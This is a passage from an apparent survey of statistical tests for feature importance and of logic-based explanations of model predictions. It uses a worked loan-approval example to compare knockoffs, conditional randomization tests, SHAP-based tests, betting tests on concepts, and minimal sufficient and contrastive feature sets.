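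How much a feature matters, given all the others, depends on its correlations with them. In a linear model, the leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score is the square of the feature's weight, multiplied by the variance in the feature that the others cannot explain. A feature with a large weight can therefore score close to zero if the others nearly determine it. Reyero Lobo and colleagues give the example of house prices, where the number of rooms and the floor area overlap. A low score for each is correct if we want to know what each adds to the other, but misleading if we want to know which features are useful for prediction.

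Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's importance without reference to any particular algorithm and use trained models only to estimate it. *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) restates their definition. Let $V(f, P)$ be the accuracy of a predictor $f$ in a population $P$, let $f_0$ be the most accurate predictor in a rich class, and let $f_{0,-j}$ be the most accurate one in that class that ignores feature $j$. The importance of feature $j$ is $V(f_0, P) - V(f_{0,-j}, P)$.

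In *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Watson and Wright (2019) turned the redrawing approach into a test. They train a model once, then replace the feature with its knockoff and record how much the error increases for each person in a separate test set. They use a t-test to check whether the average increase is above zero. The null hypothesis is that this model predicts no better with the real feature than with the knockoff.

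These null hypotheses are not the same as conditional independence, and Ewald and colleagues worked out when one implies the other. Their results concern the true scores, without sampling error:

| Method | Null hypothesis | When does a non-zero score prove relevance? | When does a zero score prove irrelevance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Retraining without the feature does not increase the error | When both models are the best possible, under squared error or cross-entropy | When both models are the best possible, under cross-entropy |
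| Williamson and colleagues | The best predictor without the feature is as accurate as the best with it | Under squared error or cross-entropy | Under cross-entropy |
| Watson and Wright | This model predicts no better with the real feature than with its knockoff | Always, if the knockoff is valid | When the model is the best possible, under cross-entropy |

Cross-entropy evaluates the whole predicted distribution, while squared error evaluates only the predicted average. Suppose two groups of borrowers repay the same amount on average, but the amounts vary more in one group. Knowing a borrower's group doesn't improve a prediction of the average, so the group has zero importance under squared error, even though the distribution of repayments depends on it. This problem doesn't arise for a yes-or-no outcome, because the average is the probability of a yes, which determines the whole distribution.

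Poor models more often cause a misleading zero. Watson and Wright tested their method on 10,000 simulated data sets with ten correlated features and four kinds of model. For numerical outcomes, it controlled false positives throughout and reached full power except when they used a linear model on nonlinear data. LOCO had too many false positives with a neural network on nonlinear data. The simulated features followed a normal distribution, for which accurate knockoffs are easy to generate, so real data may be harder. On Boston house prices, the proportion of homes built before 1940 significantly improved the predictions of a flexible model, a support vector machine, but had almost no effect on those of a linear model. An analyst who used only the linear model might have concluded that the age of the housing was irrelevant.

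Researchers disagree about whether ordinary permutation importance, which shuffles a feature without regard to the others, can reveal whether that feature is relevant given the others. Ewald and colleagues say it cannot. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the best possible predictor does not use null features (those irrelevant given the others), so shuffling them cannot affect its accuracy. Both statements hold under their own assumptions, but trained models are rarely the best possible. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, two features were nearly identical and unrelated to the outcome. A linear model gave them weights of 0.36 and –0.36, which cancelled out on unshuffled data. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation and made that feature look important. The model explained more than 99% of the variation in the outcome, so even very accurate models can have this problem. Reyero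 Lobo and colleagues know of no fully valid significance test based on ordinary permutation.

### Why no test works for every distribution

All these methods need some assumption about the data, and Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that this is unavoidable. If the variables are continuous and a test has a false positive rate of at most 5% for every distribution in which the feature is null, then it detects a relevant feature with probability at most 5%, whatever the distribution and sample size. An analyst could do equally well by ignoring the data and rejecting the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

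*On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the reason with an artificial example. Take a continuous variable $C$, and let $A$ and $B$ each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of $C$ plus separate random noise. Given $C$, $A$ provides no further information about $B$, so $A$ is null. But unless the analyst knows to look at that digit, $A$ and $B$ seem strongly related and $C$ seems irrelevant. Shah and Peters proved that for any test and any relevant feature, there is a null case like this one that the test cannot distinguish from the relevant feature. A test that usually detects the relevant feature must therefore usually give a false positive in the null case.

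The theorem does not apply if the other features take only a few values. On the lender's form, we can group applicants by income and history and run an ordinary independence test within each group. But if the form records income to the cent, almost no two applicants have the same income, and the theorem applies.

Knowing the distribution of the tested feature given the other features also avoids the problem. In He and colleagues' example, an analyst who knows how $A$ depends on $C$ knows about the thirtieth digit. The redrawn values of $A$ also depend on that digit and are just as strongly related to $B$ as the real ones, so the conditional randomization test gives no more false positives than it should. The theorem does not rule out this test because it concerns tests that are valid for all distributions, and this one is valid only for the distribution the analyst has specified.

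Other tests assume that the relationships change smoothly. Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, put people with similar values of the other features into small groups and shuffle the tested feature within each group. This is approximately valid if the distribution of either the tested feature or the outcome hardly changes within a group. Shah and Peters's generalised covariance measure predicts both the feature and the outcome from the other features, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. It is valid in large samples if both predictions improve fast enough as the data grow, but it can miss a relationship that is positive for some people and negative for others, because the two cancel out.

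Shah and Peters assumed a strict guarantee, with a single limit on false positives for all null distributions at once. Most tests in everyday use have a weaker guarantee. For each null distribution, the false positive rate eventually falls to 5% as the sample grows, but the sample size this takes is unspecified. The ordinary t-test for whether an average is zero has this weaker guarantee, and with enough data it detects any non-zero average. It was an open question whether a similar test existed for conditional independence, and two published proofs of its existence contained errors. Sutherland (2026) proved in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* that there is no such test. Every test with the weaker guarantee detects some relevant features barely more than 5% of the time, however much data we collect.

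Sutherland also found that the weaker guarantee allows much more than the strict one. If $\Delta$ measures the strength of the dependence and the analyst chooses a threshold $\delta$, there is a test whose power approaches

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\min\{1, \Delta/\delta\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted false positive rate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it eventually detects any dependence at or above the threshold, and detects dependence half as strong about 52% of the time. Lowering the threshold towards zero as the data grow would catch every relevant feature in the end, but it would also produce false positives almost every time for some null distribution at certain sample sizes.

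Few real data sets have information hidden in the thirtieth decimal place, yet popular tests still give too many false positives. According to He and colleagues, the main cause is ordinary prediction error. The widely used family of tests they studied, like the generalised covariance measure, first removes the effect of the other features from both the tested feature and the outcome. If the lender estimates the effect of income badly, some of it remains in both the guarantor data and the repayment data, and the two appear related. The reliability of a rejection therefore depends on how well the analyst estimates these effects. The researchers proved that if the analyst knew the true effects, a simple test would be valid and, with enough data, would detect any dependence. They also found that tuning these tests to detect more relevant features tends to increase false positives.

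### What a rejection says about the data

Free packages for the programming language R cover most of these methods. Watson and Wright's is called cpi, and Shah and Peters provide one for the generalised covariance measure. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer package that combines LOCO, conditional permutation and Watson and Wright's test, with several ways to redraw features. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to one fixed model, to a training procedure that might produce many models, and to the process that generated the data. Conditional independence concerns the last of these.

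If the lender's test rejects the null hypothesis for the guarantor, this is evidence that having a guarantor gives information about repayment that income and credit history do not. The result depends on which features the lender recorded. If it had also recorded savings, the guarantor might have been null. The result also doesn't show that guarantors cause people to repay, since reliable people may find it easier to get one. A suppressor variable can be relevant even if it is unrelated to repayment by itself, because it removes noise from another feature.

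A rejection also does not show that the lender's rule uses the feature, since a field the rule does not use, such as postcode, may still be relevant to repayment. The rule may also use a null feature, as with the duplicated income field. Watson and Wright's test is a partial exception, because it rejects only if a particular model loses accuracy without the real feature, which cannot happen if the model does not use that feature. But that model is usually one the analyst has trained to predict repayment, not the rule that made the decision.

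## When does a feature matter to one prediction of a fixed model?

Tests of conditional independence concern an outcome in a population, while our applicant wants to know about one decision by one finished model. Burns and colleagues point out that we cannot adapt these tests simply by replacing the outcome $Y$ with the model's output, $\hat Y = f(X)$, because the inputs completely determine the output. The null hypothesis would be that a feature adds no information about the output once we know the other features. In a neural network that connects every input to the output, changing any feature changes the output, if only in the tenth decimal place, so we know without testing that this hypothesis is false for every pixel of every photograph.

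For the lender's rule, the same null hypothesis is true of postcode and false of income, history and guarantor. The test correctly identifies the fields that the rule uses, but it gives the same list for every applicant.

### Comparing a prediction with redraws

Burns and colleagues therefore proposed a different null hypothesis. Let $S$ be the feature or group of features we want to test. We keep the applicant's other features, redraw $S$ from a reference distribution $Q(X_S \mid X_{-S} = x_{-S})$, and run the model on the altered input $\tilde X$. The null hypothesis treats the observed input as a random draw too, and states that such draws produce large outputs no more often than redrawing $S$ does:

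$$P[\,T(f(X)) > u\,] \le P[\,T(f(\tilde X)) > u\,] \quad \text{for every } u,$$

where $T$ is a test statistic, which can simply be the output itself. The features in $S$ are important if this is false.

Their Interpretability Randomization Test applies the logic of the conditional randomization test to a single input:

1. Compute $t = T(f(x))$ for the real input.
2. Redraw $S$ from the reference distribution $K$ times, and compute the statistic $\tilde t$ each time.
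3. Set $p = (1 + \text{number of redraws with } \tilde t \ge t)/(K+1)$.
4. Repeat for every feature or group, then use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate.

Repeated redraws are slow if each one requires a large generative model to repaint part of a photograph. The One-Shot Feature Test redraws each feature only once and records the difference $z = t - \tilde t$. If the feature's real value is no different from a typical redraw, $z$ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the analyst can set the threshold as with knockoffs. To detect changes in both directions, the analyst makes one more redraw and measures how far the other two outputs are from the new one.

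Burns and colleagues proved that the one-shot test controls the false discovery rate if the differences are independent. For a collection of independent inputs with up to $N$ tested features each, they proved only that the rate stays below $N$ times the target.

They tried both methods on simulated data with a target rate of 0.2. Each feature had a 30% chance of taking an unusual value, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 4. Otherwise it took an ordinary value, centred on 0 or, in the correlated version, on a weighted sum of the features before it. The reference distribution produced only ordinary values. One model was a neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. The other was discontinuous: it had 100 features in 50 pairs, and a pair added to the output only if both its members were at least 3 in size. The one-sided tests gave these results:

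| Features | Model | False discovery rate, randomization test | Power, randomization test | False discovery rate, one-shot test | Power, one-shot test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Neural network | 0.139 | 0.979 | 0.212 | 0.962 |
| Independent | Discontinuous | 0.002 | 0.393 | 0.006 | 0.836 |
| Correlated | Neural network | 0.129 | 0.716 | 0.142 | 0.611 |
| Correlated | Discontinuous | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.025 |

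False discoveries stayed below or just above the target, but the tests found almost nothing with correlated features and the discontinuous model. The simulation's design probably explains much of this. With 100 redraws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, and with 100 features, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure accepts a p-value that small only if at least five features reach it. In the correlated version, ordinary values can also exceed the threshold of 3, so a redraw often leaves the output unchanged.

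In the simulation, the neural network used all 25 features for every prediction, but under the tests' definition, a feature was truly important only if its value was unusual.

The researchers then applied the one-shot test to two leading models of the time. For Inception v3, an image classifier, they drew 222 boxes by hand on 50 photographs and used a generative model to fill each box with plausible background. At a target rate of 0.2, the test selected 72 boxes. One photograph showed two impala. Replacing the animal on the right with background lowered the predicted probability of "impala" from 0.904 to 0.307, while replacing the one on the left lowered it only to 0.898. The test selected the animal on the right, but LIME, a popular method that fits a simple linear model around one prediction, selected the one on the left.

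The test also selected a patch of empty sky beside an airship, because the generative model had generated something unrealistic there. When the researchers moved an automatically chosen set of boxes by one pixel, the selections overlapped by about 75% on average. For BERT, they tested 95,518 words from 1,000 film reviews at a target rate of 0.15. The test selected about 4% of them, often emotional words such as "terrible" and "wonderful".

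Nobody knew which features these two models relied on, so the main evidence for the selections is that they look sensible. The proved guarantee does not help either, because a false discovery rate can never exceed 1 and the guaranteed limit is no lower than that. With 222 boxes on 50 photographs, at least one photograph had five or more, which makes the limit at least five times 0.2, or 1.

### A decisive feature with a large p-value

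We can work out the randomization test exactly for our applicant, whose input is (1,1,1) and whose loan the lender approved. Since an output can't be larger than 1, the p-value with many redraws is simply the share of redraws that the lender would still approve. The table also covers a poorer district, where only 2% of applicants have an adequate income:

| Features redrawn | p-value, adequate income has probability 0.5 | p-value, adequate income has probability 0.02 |
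|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| History | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| History and guarantor | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All three | 0.375 | 0.015 |

The rule would have refused this applicant without an adequate income, yet the p-value for income is 0.5, and more redraws would not lower it. Adequate incomes are common, so we would expect an approval half the time anyway. In the poorer district, the same rule approves the same applicant for the same reasons, but income is significant at the 5% level.

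The test therefore measures how surprising an output is relative to a reference distribution. This can be useful, for example, to an oncologist who wants to know which of a patient's unusual gene values led a model to recommend an unusual treatment. But a large p-value does not show that the prediction would have stayed the same if the feature had changed.

A small p-value also does not mean that the feature had a large effect. Suppose a rare value of the feature raises a risk score from 0.200 to 0.201. Almost every redraw gives 0.200, so the p-value is close to zero, even though the difference is too small to matter in practice.

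Correlated features can hide each other's importance here too. If the form also has a field for permanent job, which always matches the field for adequate income, the p-value is 1 when we redraw either field alone and 0.5 when we redraw both together.

### What a Shapley value implies about significance

Shapley values have no built-in threshold for importance. Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, imagine a doctor who learns that a patient's age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20. Reporting only weight may leave out something important, and reporting all four tells the doctor very little. To connect such scores with hypothesis tests, they defined a null hypothesis for a feature $j$ and a context $C$, which can be any set of other features:

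$$H_0: f(\tilde X_{C \cup \{j\}}) \text{ and } f(\tilde X_C) \text{ have the same distribution.}$$

Here $\tilde X_C$ has the applicant's values for the features in $C$, and its other features are drawn from their distribution conditional on those values. The null hypothesis is that also fixing feature $j$ does not change the distribution of outputs.

To test it, we fix $C$ and $j$, draw the remaining features $L$ times, and summarise the $L$ outputs in a statistic $t$, such as their average. We then fix only $C$ and compute the same statistic $K$ times, each from $L$ new draws, and obtain the p-value as before. If $C$ contains all the other features and $L = 1$, this is the Interpretability Randomization Test.

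Each context also has a marginal contribution, $\gamma = f_{C \cup \{j\}}(x) - f_C(x)$, and the Shapley value is a weighted average of these. Teneggi and colleagues showed that $\gamma$ limits the expected p-value when $L = 1$ and the model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. Let $\Gamma$ be the difference between one random output with the feature fixed and one without, so that its average is $\gamma$. A redraw counts against the feature when $\Gamma \le 0$, which gives

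$$\mathbb{E}[p] = \frac{1 + K\,P(\Gamma \le 0)}{K+1}.$$

The quantity $1 - \Gamma$ is never negative and its average is $1 - \gamma$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it is at least 1 is no greater than its average. Therefore $P(\Gamma \le 0) \le 1 - \gamma$, and for large $K$ the expected p-value is at most $1 - \gamma$.

The contribution $\gamma$ must exceed 0.95 to guarantee an expected p-value below 0.05. When $\gamma$ is negative, the expected p-value is at least $\gamma^2$ by a similar argument, so we should not expect to reject the null hypothesis if the contribution is below about –0.22. Contributions between –0.22 and 0.95 are compatible with either result.

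Two features can have about the same contribution but different p-values, because the contribution is an average difference, while the p-value depends on how often the redrawn output is at least as large as the original output. When we fix the applicant's history and guarantor, income raises the restricted prediction from 1/2 to 1, so its contribution is 0.5, and its p-value is also 0.5. If a rare value of another feature raises a risk score from 0.2 to 0.7, almost every redraw gives 0.2, so the contribution is again about 0.5, but the p-value is near zero.

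The bound for a whole Shapley value $\phi_j$ is weaker still. It concerns the null hypothesis that feature $j$ makes no difference in any context. Twice the weighted average of the p-values from all contexts is a valid p-value for this hypothesis, and for large $K$ its expected value is at most

$$2(1 - \phi_j).$$

The bound is below 0.05 only if the Shapley value is above 0.975, so one feature must move the output across almost its whole range. If the Shapley value is below 0.5, the bound is greater than 1 and therefore uninformative. In the loan example, income has a Shapley value of 11/24, so its bound is 13/12.

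A score close enough to 1 also implies that the feature matters in every context separately, but the allowed gap becomes extremely small as the number of features grows. With 20 features, the score must be within about 1/1,800,000 of 1 for this bound to be informative.

Teneggi and colleagues illustrated the problem with images of blood smears and a network trained to detect a type of infected cell. They treated each quarter of an image as a feature, which gives eight contexts per quarter. When only one quarter contained an infected cell, that quarter's Shapley value was about 1 and all eight of its p-values were near zero. When two quarters contained infected cells, each had a Shapley value of about 0.5. Either one was enough for a positive result, so each mattered only in the four contexts that left out the other. The individual tests detected this, but the bound based on the Shapley value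 could not reject the overall null hypothesis, even though it was clearly false.

Two later methods assess a feature's significance in a population, so neither would show our applicant which advantages mattered. Salem (2026), in *Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test*, returns to testing whether a feature is conditionally independent of an outcome. *MinShap* (2026) keeps the Shapley orderings but takes a feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. This resembles judging a feature by its largest p-value across the orderings, a cautious approach that the paper then relaxes.

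### How averaging reverses the verdict

The bounds above use a single draw on each side of the comparison. Averaging more draws can completely change the result. Suppose we test income with history and guarantor fixed. With income fixed too, the output is always 1. With income redrawn, the average of $L$ outputs reaches 1 only if all $L$ draws have an adequate income, which happens with probability $1/2^L$. With $K = 99$ the results are:

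| Outputs averaged ($L$) | Chance that a redrawn average reaches 1 | Expected p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.505 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.041 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 0.011 |

The applicant, the rule and the population are the same in each row. The insignificant result and the significant ones are all valid, because a valid test only has to limit false positives. The null hypothesis is false for income, since the lender always approves applicants like this one when their income is adequate but approves only half of them when we redraw their income. One draw is too few to detect this reliably, but ten are usually enough.

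However, averaging brings back a version of the original problem. As $L$ grows, the p-value approaches its minimum, $1/(K+1)$, for every feature with a positive contribution, however small. In an ordinary study, the p-value indicates how much the limited data can support. Here the analyst can run the model as often as the budget allows, so significance partly reflects the amount of computation. Estimating $\gamma$ and reporting its size is a simpler way to assess whether the average contribution is positive.

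Repeated draws are harder to avoid when the model itself is random, as large language models usually are. The same prompt can produce different answers, so a single comparison can't show whether changing the prompt made a difference. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test the null hypothesis that the original and altered prompts produce the same distribution of answers. They collect $k$ answers to each prompt and convert every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then check whether the original prompt's answers resemble each other in the same way as they resemble the altered prompt's answers. To obtain a p-value, they repeatedly shuffle all $2k$ answers between the two groups and redo the calculation.

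This tests one change the analyst has chosen, such as a different patient history in a medical question, so it does not matter how common the original wording was. The result still depends on $k$. The researchers report the size of the shift as well as the p-value. Failing to reject the null hypothesis means only that their similarity measure did not detect a difference in meaning.

### Betting on human-readable concepts

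A radiologist may want to know whether a model used the size of a lung nodule, which no single pixel represents. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2023) uses knockoffs to select concepts for image classification while controlling the false discovery rate. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) lets users name the concepts they want to test, and develops tests for individual images as well as whole populations.

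They work with vision-language models such as CLIP, which represent images and text as lists of numbers in the same space. A classifier then uses the image's list, $H$, to make its prediction. To measure how much of a concept such as "stripes" an image contains, they compare $H$ with the list for that word. Call the result $Z_j$. They define three null hypotheses:

- Global: the prediction is independent of $Z_j$ across the population.
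- Global conditional: the prediction is independent of $Z_j$ given all the other concepts.
- Local: for one image, fixing concept $j$ at its observed value does not change the distribution of predictions, given that some chosen set of other concepts is already fixed.

The conditional version avoids the difficulty that arises with pixels. Around 20 concepts cannot determine the hundreds of numbers in $H$, so many representations are compatible with the same concepts, and the prediction can still vary when the concepts are fixed.

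To test these hypotheses, Teneggi and Sulam use a betting game. A bettor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis in each round:

$$M_0 = 1, \qquad M_t = M_{t-1}(1 + v_t \kappa_t),$$

where $M_t$ is the wealth after round $t$, $v_t$ is the fraction staked and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, both between –1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected payoff is zero and the game is fair. The probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. The analyst can therefore check after every round and reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

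In each round, the local test generates two random predictions, one with the concept fixed and one without fixing it. A scoring function is learned from earlier rounds to give higher scores to predictions with the concept fixed. The payoff is the difference between the two scores, mapped to a value between –1 and 1. Under the null hypothesis, the two predictions are interchangeable, so gains and losses are equally likely.

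In a simplified game for our applicant, each round compares the decision with a feature fixed to the decision with it redrawn. The payoff is 1 if the lender approves only with the feature fixed, –1 if it approves only with the feature redrawn, and 0 otherwise. We always stake half our wealth, so each win multiplies it by 1.5 and eight wins take it past 20. When we test income with history and guarantor fixed, we win half the rounds and never lose, so rejection takes 16 rounds on average. When we test history with only income fixed, we win a quarter of the rounds, and rejection takes 32 on average. When we test history with both income and guarantor fixed, we never win, and our wealth stays at 1.

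The test rejects the null hypothesis for income because, like averaging, it makes new draws in every round. The number of rounds it needs still depends on the reference distribution. In the district where 2% of applicants have an adequate income, the test would need only about eight rounds for income.

Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by importance using the time to rejection, but they leave open what statistical guarantees these times have. Stopping early also saves computation, since ordinary randomization tests may redraw a whole data set a hundred times. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) explains the bettor's wealth as the return on a dollar bet before the outcome is known. The reciprocal of a p-value is more like the return on a bet chosen after seeing the outcome, and it can exaggerate the evidence.

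When testing several concepts, the bettor needs more wealth to reject a null hypothesis. With 20 concepts and a false discovery rate of 5%, the first rejection requires a wealth of 400, the second 200, the third about 133, and so on. These thresholds control the false discovery rate however the tests depend on each other.

The researchers first checked the local test on a network that counted coloured digits in synthetic images. In the data, the number of green fives affected the number of red threes only if the image also contained orange threes. The test reproduced this pattern in the network's predictions for individual images. Grad-CAM, a common way to make saliency maps, highlighted only the red threes. The conditional test was less reliable with little data. With 100 samples, it ranked an irrelevant digit above the green fives.

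Results on real photographs were mixed. For each of ten animal categories, the researchers tested ten concepts that were common in the category and ten that were absent, then measured the fraction of the ten top-ranked concepts that were common. Averaged over eight vision-language models, the global test scored 0.65, the conditional test 0.57, and an older method based on a linear model 0.53. Random ranking would average 0.5. This scoring may be somewhat unfair to all three methods, since a model can reasonably use the absence of stripes to recognise an animal.

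The local test scored 0.93 on bird photographs when the researchers fixed one or two other concepts, and 0.88 when they fixed four. They used human annotations of each bird, which an ordinary user would not have, instead of the model's own estimates of which concepts were present. On another set of photographs without such annotations, the different models agreed less on which concepts were important.

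All of these tests require samples from the distribution of some concepts or representations given others, and the researchers had to estimate this distribution. The tests also depend on the scoring function, and in one simulation a linear scoring function almost never detected a conditional dependence, however strong it was. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares six payoff rules for such tests, including the one that Teneggi and Sulam used.

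Other researchers have applied error control to parts of a network that nobody named in advance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses knockoffs on features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder, extracted from a model's internal activity. It reports 129 discoveries at a false discovery rate of 10% and takes this to mean that at most 10% of them are false. However, the guarantee only limits the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions, so more than 10% of any particular list may be false.

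*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) groups the units in each layer of a network into a tree of clusters. It tests the whole layer first and examines smaller clusters only inside those that pass. To pass, a cluster of $m$ units in a layer of $M$ units must have a p-value of at most $\alpha m/M$. This limits the probability of any false finding in the layer to $\alpha$, if the individual tests are valid. The researchers applied the method to a network that predicts the activity of DNA in different cell types of zebrafish embryos, and the clusters it found corresponded to known regulatory patterns. When the tests use the units' activity, a finding means that a cluster carries information about the real DNA measurements that the rest of the layer doesn't, but the network might not use that information. To find the units that the network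 relies on, the researchers repeated the tests, replacing activity with scores for how much each unit contributes to the output.

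## Which features are enough to fix a prediction?

The Interpretability Randomization Test gives income a different p-value in a poorer district, although the applicant and the lender's rule are the same. Definitions from logic avoid this by considering every possible value of the missing features, however rare. A set of features $S$ is sufficient for the prediction on $x$ if

$$f(x_S, z_{\bar S}) = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z,$$

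where $(x_S, z_{\bar S})$ completes the input by taking the features in $S$ from $x$ and the rest from $z$.

Our applicant's adequate income ($x_1$) and clean history ($x_2$) form a sufficient set, because the lender approves anyone who has both, with or without a guarantor ($x_3$). Income and guarantor are also sufficient. Income alone is not, because the lender refuses people who have neither a clean history nor a guarantor. History and guarantor are not sufficient either, because the lender refuses anyone whose income is inadequate. All three features together are sufficient, but we can drop history or guarantor from the set and approval is still certain. The applicant therefore has two minimal sufficient sets, $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$, since dropping a feature from either would leave approval uncertain.

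A sufficient set stays sufficient when we add a feature, because fixing another feature can only rule out completions. This property, called monotonicity, lets us check that a set is minimal by removing one feature at a time and testing whether the rest are still sufficient.

### One idea, three names

Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, called minimal sufficient sets "PI-explanations", where PI stands for "prime implicant". In logic, an implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if every condition is needed for that guarantee. Their classifiers calculate a probability and compare it with a threshold. The result is a yes-or-no function of the features, however complicated the calculation, so it has prime implicants like any other logical formula.

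In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018) applied the idea to any model that can be written as a set of logical or numerical constraints, including neural networks. They called the feature sets abductive explanations because abduction means reasoning from an observation (here, the prediction) to hypotheses that would account for it (here, the feature values).

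Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, used the name "sufficient reasons" and added two related concepts. The complete reason for a decision joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For our applicant, it is "adequate income and clean history, or adequate income and guarantor". A feature value is necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, as adequate income does here. Under their definitions, a decision was made "because" of certain features only if those features are its single sufficient reason. Our applicant has two sufficient reasons, so neither qualifies. An applicant with an adequate income, a clean history and no guarantor has only one, so the lender approves that loan because of income and history.

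These definitions hold each feature at its exact value, which can be more specific than necessary when a feature has many values. If a lender requires an income of 40,000 and an applicant earns 52,000, a clean history and an income of exactly 52,000 are sufficient for approval, but so are a clean history and any income of at least 40,000. *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) describes "general" sufficient reasons, which allow these weaker conditions and so convey more about the decision.

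### Minimal and minimum sets

A minimal set has no feature to spare, while a minimum set is the smallest of all. Our applicant's two minimal sets both have two features, so both are also minimum. Shih and colleagues give an example where the two differ. A university's classifier admits a student if it puts the probability of a positive outcome at 0.5 or more, based on work experience, a first application, the entrance exam and grades. One student has all four in their favour, and the decision has three minimal sufficient sets:

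| Minimal sufficient set | Size | Lowest probability if the rest are unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience, grades | 2 | 0.91 |
| Work experience, first application, exam | 3 | 0.56 |
| First application, exam, grades | 3 | 0.61 |

Only the first set is minimum. The second is still minimal, because if we also make one of its features unfavourable, the probability falls to 0.26 or less.

In practice, minimal sets are often only slightly larger than minimum sets. In a 2018 study, Ignatiev and colleagues trained small neural networks on 12 data sets and were able to compute minimum sets for nine of them. On those nine, the minimal sets they found were larger by between 0.1 and 2 features on average. Finding a minimum set usually takes much more computation, so most methods compute a minimal one instead.

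### What would have to change

An applicant may also want to know what could have led to a refusal. A contrastive set is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction while all other features stay fixed. For our applicant, $\{x_1\}$ is contrastive, since losing the adequate income is enough for a refusal. The other contrastive set is $\{x_2, x_3\}$, since losing both the clean history and the guarantor leads to a refusal but losing only one does not.

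The minimal sufficient sets and the contrastive sets determine each other. A hitting set for a collection shares at least one member with every set in the collection, and it is minimal if removing any member would leave some set unhit. To hit both contrastive sets, $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, we need $x_1$ and at least one of $x_2$ and $x_3$. The minimal hitting sets are therefore $\{x_1, x_2\}$ and $\{x_1, x_3\}$, which are the minimal sufficient sets. Conversely, $x_1$ alone hits both sufficient sets. Without it, we need $x_2$ to hit the first and $x_3$ to hit the second. The minimal hitting sets are therefore $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2, x_3\}$, which are the contrastive sets.

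Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that for every prediction, the minimal sufficient sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive sets, and vice versa. They derived this from Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis, but there is also a short direct argument. A set $S$ is not sufficient when changes outside $S$ can alter the prediction, which means that some contrastive set lies outside $S$. So $S$ is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive set. Conversely, changes to a set $C$ can alter the prediction exactly when the features outside $C$ are not sufficient. By monotonicity, this happens when those features contain no minimal sufficient set, which means that $C$ hits every minimal sufficient set.

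The complete reason gives both the minimal sufficient sets and the contrastive sets. We can write our applicant's complete reason as a list of alternatives, $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_3)$, where each alternative is a minimal sufficient set. We can also write it as a list of requirements, $x_1 \wedge (x_2 \vee x_3)$, where each requirement corresponds to a contrastive set. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) proves that requirements correspond to contrastive explanations in general.

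*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature therefore belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some contrastive set. A feature that can change the prediction by itself must belong to every sufficient set. The duality theorem covers changes to any other prediction, so it no longer applies if a model sorts applicants into "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a manager" and we ask only what would have led to a referral.

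Contrastive sets can reveal what a model has learned. In the 2020 study, Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model to distinguish real handwritten digits from ones generated by a neural network. For a real image of a six, many of the pixels that could each reverse the prediction alone lay at the edge of the image, far from the digit. The generated images often had a few grey pixels there and the real ones rarely did, so the model had learned to detect a flaw in the generator. Over 100 images, about 40% of the pixels that SHAP ranked highest also belonged to the smallest contrastive sets, compared with roughly 8% expected by chance.

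### Weaker guarantees

Strict sufficiency can require very large sets of features. On images of handwritten digits, the minimal sets in the 2018 study contained about 64% of the 784 pixels on average, because the guarantee must hold for every possible image, including meaningless ones. Researchers have weakened the definition in several ways to get shorter explanations.

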